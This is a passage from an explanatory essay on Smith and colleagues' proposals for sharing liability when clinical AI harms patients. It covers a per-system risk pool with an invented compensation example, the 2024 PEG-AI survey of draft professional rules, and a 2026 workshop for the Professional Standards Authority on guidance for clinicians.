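The worry about changing answers still applies. One of the products discussed at the workshop uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes, and such a model's output can vary even when nobody has updated it. Participants also noted that the model underneath a product may change without this being clearly visible. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists managing repeated updates safely among the critical, unresolved problems identified in its pilot.

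The ethical argument applies even if the system does not learn on the ward. The pneumonia model's mistake came from its original training data and would have been there on the first day. If anything, updates make the developer's position harder to defend, because the developer chooses to release them, whereas it could at least claim that it had not chosen what a self-training system learned.

### How risk pooling would work

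Smith and colleagues conclude that developers, clinicians and healthcare institutions should share responsibility. They want clinicians who had no part in developing a system to examine it before use, with clinical trials and published results. The parties would agree criteria for dividing responsibility before deployment and apply them to each incident afterwards, and clinicians could not blame the software whenever something went wrong.

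Smith's thesis bases the shared model on contractarian theories, which hold that rules are justified if the people bound by them would agree to them. *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making* presents risk pooling as an example of the model in practice. It would let developers accept responsibility in advance and provide for harmed patients, and clinicians would no longer take all the blame.

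In the position paper, Smith proposes a separate pool for each system. A larger pool could cover several systems from different developers, but she thinks separate ones would be simpler and more transparent. Everyone involved in designing, supplying and using a system would join its pool before clinicians started to use it. A harmed patient would claim from the pool, and a court could examine the members' legal positions later.

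In an invented example, ten hospitals use the surgical ward program, and the parties expect it to lead to £1 million in compensation a year. They provisionally agree that the developer will pay 50%, the hospitals 40% and the clinicians 10%. The developer pays in £500,000, each hospital pays £40,000, and the clinicians, or more likely their employers, pay £100,000 between them.

The man who developed sepsis claims £200,000, and the pool pays him within a few months. A court then finds that the developer had tested the program on too few patients recovering from bowel surgery, that the hospital had not trained its staff to use it, and that the nurse should have acted on his colour. It assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer, 20% to the hospital and 10% to the nurse.

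| | Provisional share of the £200,000 | Share after the finding | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | £100,000 | £140,000 | pays £40,000 more |
| Hospitals | £80,000 | £40,000 | get £40,000 back |
| Clinicians | £20,000 | £20,000 | none |

The patient keeps his £200,000 whatever the court decides. Smith does not explain how the members would settle up afterwards, so the last column shows only one possibility. The column still shows how she distinguishes risk pooling from enterprise liability, which Jessica Allain proposed in 2013 for systems like Watson. Both would cover the patient's loss through insurance, but in Smith's scheme each member contributes only in line with its own liability.

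### What the scheme leaves open

Smith does not say what the patient would have to prove. If he must show that the program caused his injury, the program's opacity is as much of a problem as it is in court. If he only has to show that a clinician used the program and that he then got worse, the pool will pay many people who would have got worse anyway.

She also gives no method for setting the shares. She suggests that members could adjust their contributions as courts decide cases, taking account of ethical considerations as well as precedent. But risk pooling is supposed to help because there are no precedents, so somebody would have to set the first contributions without them. A large developer negotiating with a small hospital might get its own share set very low.

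Two of the scheme's aims are also in tension. Smith hopes it will avoid the need for negligence claims, but setting contributions in line with liability requires someone to decide who was liable. The nurse might still face that dispute, even though the patient would not. In the invented case, the nurse still ends up with a finding against her, which is much of what Smith and colleagues object to when they say that an employer's insurance does not solve the problem.

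A separate pool for each system could also run out of money easily. Insurance works by spreading risk, and a single £5 million claim would use up five years of contributions to the hypothetical pool. A software fault could injure patients in all ten hospitals at once. A larger pool could absorb such claims more easily, but without the transparency that Smith wants.

The health service in England already has its own pool for negligence claims. Each trust's contribution depends on factors such as its specialties, number of clinical staff and past claims, according to NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts frequently asked questions*. NHS Resolution, which runs the scheme, confirmed in guidance published in September 2026 that its schemes cover negligence claims when clinicians use AI, subject to the usual terms. It also warned that a member that agrees in a contract to carry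 the risk itself may face additional liability.

A hospital that already pays into an existing scheme might pay twice for the same risk if it joined Smith's pool. To avoid this, either the new pool would have to pay first and reduce what the hospital owes to the existing scheme, or the existing scheme could pay the patient and recover the developer's share. The second option is simpler to set up, and a hospital could arrange part of it now by requiring the supplier to indemnify it. Parties could set up a voluntary fund by contract, but only the legislation that Fotheringham and Smith want could make an unwilling developer join.

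Whether pooling would make people less careful depends on how the contributions work. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* describes the two purposes of civil liability as compensating victims and giving those responsible an economic reason to stop causing harm. Smith accepts that a pool does not itself make AI safer, but argues that paying into one would encourage developers to improve their systems and clinicians to use them carefully. This is plausible for a developer that now expects to pay nothing, but a 40% share weakens the incentive for a hospital that now expects to pay everything. Charging more to members with worse records, as the existing scheme does, would strengthen the incentive for both. Individual clinicians would probably notice little difference, since their employers pay either way and their regulators can still discipline them.

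### Responses and alternatives

There has been little detailed published criticism of risk pooling. Lawton and colleagues, who discuss it directly, think it might stop clinicians from absorbing all the liability, but point out that it is still only a proposal and would leave the doctor with the same choice between accepting and rejecting the machine's recommendation.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) raise a problem for any shared model, although they are not replying to Smith. When many people could be responsible, each may leave it to the others, as bystanders do in an emergency. They think gaps in responsibility come from institutions managing the sharing badly, not from sharing itself. On this view, Smith's insistence on agreeing the arrangements before deployment is more important than the fund.

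Other writers would divide responsibility differently. Berz puts more of the burden on the institutions that approve AI but still holds the clinician legally accountable for the decision. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* proposes joint liability for clinicians and hospitals as an interim measure, with developers brought in later. That would be easier to introduce than a pool, but it would initially leave out developers, the party Smith most wants to include.

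In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) go further and argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating medical injuries without asking who was at fault. This would remove the dispute over how to share responsibility, and the patient could be paid without the nurse being found negligent. It would also remove Smith's link between what a developer pays and what it did wrong, unless the scheme charged developers according to the harm their systems caused.

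## Her pilot study and workshop on guidance for clinicians

Risk pooling needs either willing developers or an Act of Parliament. Professional regulators could write guidance for clinicians without either, and since 2023 Smith has been trying to persuade them to do so.

### The missing guidance

Smith, Downer and Ives published *Clinicians and AI use* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in August 2023. The paper responded to two 2022 reports by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. They found that people who develop, sell or buy clinical AI already had guidance, but the clinicians who would use it on patients had very little. One report told clinicians to follow whatever their regulators had developed and to apply general principles of good practice. Smith and her colleagues thought this was like asking clinicians "to make it up as they go along".

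In *AI in healthcare*, a companion blog post, Smith, Downer and Ives write that clinicians who use AI "will underwrite its safety". In their view, clinicians are responsible for the software's effects as well as their own actions. Unlike an insurance underwriter, who charges for taking on a risk and can turn it down, a nurse gets nothing extra and may find it hard to refuse.

Smith and colleagues looked at the codes of conduct for doctors, nurses and midwives, and other health and care professions. These codes are written for human colleagues and equipment that behaves predictably. Doctors must explain treatment in a way the patient can understand, which is difficult if the recommendation came from an opaque system. They must also stop unsafe colleagues from harming patients, but the codes give no guidance on when to overrule a program. The researchers also considered the practice for "smart"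 ventilators, which adjust their own settings while a clinician watches almost constantly. Such supervision is less useful for a system that finds patterns no human would see.

They want a single document for all regulated clinicians, agreed between the regulators and professional bodies and perhaps the unions. The closest thing to this was the Society of Radiographers' guidance on AI, which covers only one professional group. With shared guidance, patients would know what to expect whoever was treating them. Professions also share more tasks than they used to, such as prescribing, so under separate rules two clinicians could do the same job with the same software to different standards. The regulators had already shown they could act together when they issued a joint statement early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

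The document might set out what clinicians need to know before using a system, how to allow for its biases, how to report faults, and when to rely on their own knowledge instead. It could also recommend that clinicians and developers share responsibility for harm. Smith and colleagues accept that guidance cannot make a bad product safe, and they want the products properly regulated first.

They say the document must be loose enough to cover any system and strict enough to define misconduct. They criticise the existing codes as too general to guide anyone, but a document for every profession and every kind of clinical AI could easily have the same problem.

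### The 2024 pilot

Smith and Ives then drafted some possible rules and asked people what they thought of them. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, published in *AI & Society* in March 2025, reports the results. Smith and Ives took six themes and 15 rules from existing documents, including the radiographers' guidance and a World Health Organization report. Their online survey ran from 14 May to 14 June 2024. Respondents could rate each theme and rule as essential, important, somewhat important or not important, or choose "don't know", and could add comments.

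Forty-two people replied, including 19 patients, 13 health professionals and seven academics, but only one worked for a regulator or the PSA. Eighteen were disabled, a proportion nearly twice that in the UK population. Most respondents were women, and most described themselves as white.

Preventing harm to patients had by far the most support of the six themes, with 39 people calling it essential. The others were fairness, patients' autonomy, professionals' autonomy, accountability and responsibility. When the survey defined responsibility as praise or blame for the outcome of using AI, only 16 people thought it essential, and six did not know.

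The table gives the 15 proposed rules in shortened form, with the number of people who chose each rating.

| Proposed rule | Essential | Important | Somewhat or not important | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw AI suspected of posing a risk that nobody can mitigate | 38 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Use AI only within one's own competence | 34 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Follow data protection guidance | 33 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
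| Mitigate and report problems | 32 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge, mitigate or reject unfair outputs | 29 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Use AI only for its designed purpose | 28 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep one's own role in care and judge each recommendation | 28 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Keep adequate records of AI use | 28 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Use only AI that an authoritative body has approved | 26 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Know that one is responsible for using AI and for the effects | 26 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
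| Be able to justify using a recommendation | 25 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Avoid AI known to be biased against the patient unless one can mitigate it | 23 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Let patients know when clinicians use AI | 23 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Get informed consent before using AI | 20 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Let patients with capacity refuse AI | 18 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Every rule had majority support, but the three about patients' choices received the most ratings below "important". Some respondents wanted to opt in or out of AI. Others pointed out that clinicians do not discuss every tool they use. One asked what would happen to a patient who refused AI if there was no other treatment.

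People also disagreed about the rule on designed purpose. Supporters thought other uses would be untested. Critics compared such uses to the way doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for something other than its original purpose, such as a diabetes drug for weight loss.

The rule that clinicians are responsible for their use of AI does not fit easily with Smith's argument for sharing responsibility. It leaves room for others to be responsible too, but does not mention the developer or the hospital. One respondent would accept it only if clinicians had a real option not to use the system, and another wanted the employer to be jointly responsible. If regulators adopted the rule as it stands, they could cite it to the nurse on the surgical ward but not to the developer.

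The comments led Smith and Ives to add three more rules. Clinicians should have training before they use AI, keep up the skills they need to work without it, and allow for "drift" when they decide whether to use it for a particular patient. Drift happens when the world changes after a system's training. A dictation program that nobody has updated, for example, may not recognise the name of a new drug.

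The rule about drift may be too demanding for clinicians. One survey respondent said that they would lack both the tools and the expertise to judge whether a system was still safe as its performance changed, and an attendee at the later workshop thought it unfair to expect this of them. It would make more sense for developers and hospitals to monitor drift and warn clinicians about it.

Smith and Ives say that the results represent only the people who replied. They recruited through social media and existing networks, and the survey was so long, at 76 questions, that many people gave much shorter answers towards the end. The government also called a general election eight days after the survey opened, and one person said they could not take part because they had a duty to stay politically impartial.

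Even with a larger sample, the ratings would be weak evidence about which rules regulators should adopt. Few people would oppose preventing harm or keeping records, and someone who thought a rule was wrong could only call it "not important" or explain in a comment. The comments are more useful because they show where a rule would be hard to follow.

Smith and Ives describe this work as a starting point and reject the idea that it was "ethics by opinion poll". In an undated presentation, *Professional Ethical Guidance for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (PEG-AI)*, they proposed a wider review of ethical frameworks and a second survey, followed by a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions to see whether they can agree. They also proposed an "AI risk observatory", where clinicians and others could report problems.

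### The workshop for the Professional Standards Authority

The PSA commissioned Smith and Ives to run an online workshop on 27 February 2026. The participants were 17 service users, 16 people from regulators, one from an accredited register and four others. Accredited registers list practitioners whose occupations have no statutory regulator, and the PSA checks that the registers meet its standards.

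Professionals who use AI were not represented at the workshop because their professional bodies had separate meetings with the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the organisers did not want to duplicate. This is a serious gap, because clinicians are best placed to say whether they could follow a rule on a busy shift.

Attendees discussed examples of the rules from the pilot in the morning and worked in mixed groups on five scenarios in the afternoon. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* with two members of the PSA's staff. Its account of the workshop follows the PSA's four questions.

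**What should be in place for responsible adoption?** Attendees wanted training throughout a professional's career, starting with a shared foundation and becoming more specific to the service and the technology. Some asked for protected time for training, while another worried that it would add to existing workloads. Attendees also wanted an easy way to report problems that patients and families could use too, perhaps like the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for medicines and devices. Because users may not recognise an error, one attendee also suggested monitoring performance automatically.

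Attendees could not settle who should be responsible for harm. They wanted regulators to clarify this, but many thought it depended on the case, and some insisted that the professional was ultimately responsible for using AI.

Two of the scenarios show why it is difficult to generalise. In one, a social worker with too many cases skims an AI summary and submits it as the official record. The summary wrongly reports suicidal thoughts, and the client has to go through a distressing mental health assessment. An attendee held the social worker responsible for the record's accuracy, and the group compared the software to dictation, where the person dictating has always had to check the typed notes. In the other, an AI system flags a tumour on a scan that looks clear to the radiographer. The group put most of the responsibility on the developer and the hospital. Both professionals used AI, but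 the social worker could have compared the summary with what the client had said, while the radiographer had nothing to check the output against.

Attendees agreed that individual users could not and should not be the ones to find problems before deployment. They thought developers, the MHRA, NICE and the organisations buying the systems should do it, but did not want developers to be the only people testing their own products. One group noted that social care had no equivalent of the MHRA or NICE to check products before they reached the market.

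**Should the focus be on learning or blame?** Nearly everyone wanted people to learn from mistakes, and some wanted this to be "no-fault". Others feared that a no-fault approach would encourage people to accept AI uncritically, and pointed out that sometimes somebody is at fault. A common middle position was that professionals should be able to admit mistakes without fear of punishment but still have to answer for some of them, such as repeating the same error. Some doubted that this would work while patients could still sue.

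### The dental practice that could not understand its patients

Another scenario concerns Angus, who calls his dental practice about an appointment. The practice uses AI chatbots and apps for all enquiries, bookings and pre-check assessments, and the system cannot understand his accent. He goes to A&E instead and waits a long time, and the staff decide his problem is dental and not urgent. A review finds that other patients with strong regional accents, and some whose first language is not English, have had similar trouble. Many have given up trying to contact the practice.

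The group discussing the scenario put most of the responsibility on the developer, whose system could not understand all accents. They also held the practice partly responsible, because it should have looked into this before buying and using the system. But one attendee, speaking as a regulator, said that regulators usually could not pursue the developer, so they would concentrate on the organisation or individuals using the software.

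Smith found this same imbalance in her literature review, although in Angus's case no dentist had followed bad advice. He never got far enough for anyone to make a clinical decision about him. A rule telling dentists to check AI outputs would have done little to help him, and having a person review all the practice's contacts did not help him either.

Guidance for the practice would have been more useful. The practice could have tried the system with a range of callers, kept a phone line to a receptionist, and counted how many people hung up. The group also wanted it to report the fault to the developer and warn others using similar systems. They recognised that this is harder in private practice, where someone may work almost alone, than in the NHS.

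### Do clinicians need new standards?

Attendees disagreed mainly about whether existing professional standards are enough. Some thought the standards already covered AI and that regulators should help people apply them, while others wanted more specific guidance. Attendees broadly supported consistency between regulators, but one thought "AI" was too wide a category to be useful, because guidance on all AI could become so general "it stops saying anything". This attendee thought regulators should instead write about individual technologies according to their risks.

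Smith and colleagues suggest consistent principles across the professions, with more detail for particular professions and uses. They think entirely new principles are probably unnecessary. The emphasis has changed since 2023, when Smith, Downer and Ives called existing standards "entirely unsuitable" for clinical AI, though co-authors from the PSA may have influenced the newer wording. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both call for guidance on how to use AI.

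The workshop report gives an example of what such guidance might require. A professional would have to make sure the system was approved for the purpose, follow the instructions, check that the output looked plausible, and report errors, so the employer would need to provide a way to report them.

Under this guidance, the nurse on the surgical ward would have had to question a recommendation that did not fit her patient's colour. Doing so might have prevented the harm, but if she had ignored the guidance, her regulator would have had a clearer case against her. If the patient had looked well and she had followed all four steps, she would have had a good defence. Guidance can therefore protect clinicians or expose them to blame, but it does not make the developer share that blame.

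Guidance may not settle legal responsibility. In 2023, Smith, Downer and Ives hoped that unified guidance could end the uncertainty about who was responsible. According to the workshop report, however, the law must determine this, and regulators can only explain when it is reasonable to use or reject AI.

Attendees also disagreed about consent. Some wanted it to cover AI explicitly, while others thought patients should have information and a choice but need not give formal consent every time. Technical problems prevented some attendees from participating fully. Smith and colleagues do not say how many people held each view, and they present their main findings as points to explore, not as recommendations.

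### What Smith and Ives want

In their May 2026 blog for the PSA, Smith and Ives reported the workshop's main points and then gave their own view. They want unified guidance that would apply equally to a cardiologist and a social worker in the community. They had argued for this before the workshop, and the attendees did not reach agreement on it. They also want guidance on the appropriate limits of AI in practice, and hope that clear standards will help professionals and patients challenge unsafe uses.

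People at the workshop feared that employers would use any time saved by AI to have clinicians see more patients, leaving too little time to check its outputs. Smith and Ives share this concern and say that employers must leave enough time in the working day for these checks. Without that time, a rule requiring clinicians to check everything would mainly help to identify clinicians who had broken it.

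### Guidance and policy since 2023

In March 2025, Smith and Ives wrote that no healthcare professional regulator had yet followed the Society of Radiographers in producing guidance on AI. In April 2026, the workshop report cited a resource on AI and innovative technologies from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and standards of proficiency for radiographers that were updated in 2023. It still described the available guidance as limited and aimed at a few disciplines.

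An attendee speaking for another regulator said the regulator had published AI guidance linked to its practice standards. Its registrants often worked alone and looked to it for answers, but it did not always have the expertise to tell them what the guidance meant in a particular case. Publishing a document does not solve that problem, and a single document for every profession might make it worse unless someone is available to interpret it.

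The National Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. It said that healthcare professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, 2026, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*).

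The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system. For professionals, the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) suggests that the changes could bring better evidence about AI tools, clearer responsibilities and stronger training. Smith has been asking for similar changes, and the Professional Standards Authority's *Who is responsible?* (2026) confirms that the PSA was using the workshop's findings in its contributions to the Commission. This does not show that the workshop changed any of the recommendations, since many other people and organisations gave evidence. The government's response accepting the recommendations sets out priorities and first steps for putting them into practice, but does not explain what a clinician should do when she disagrees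 with a program.
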